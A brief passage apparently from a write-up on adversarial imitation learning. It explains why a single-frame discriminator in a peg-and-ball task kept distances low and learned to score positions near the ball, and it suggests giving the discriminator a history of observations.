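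Part of the explanation may be that training sometimes froze the discriminator, depending on its accuracy, which would keep the measured distance low. The discriminator also saw only one frame at a time. When the researchers probed it, its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned that experts stay close to the ball. They suggest giving it a history of observations, because a single frame limits it to static features such as position.
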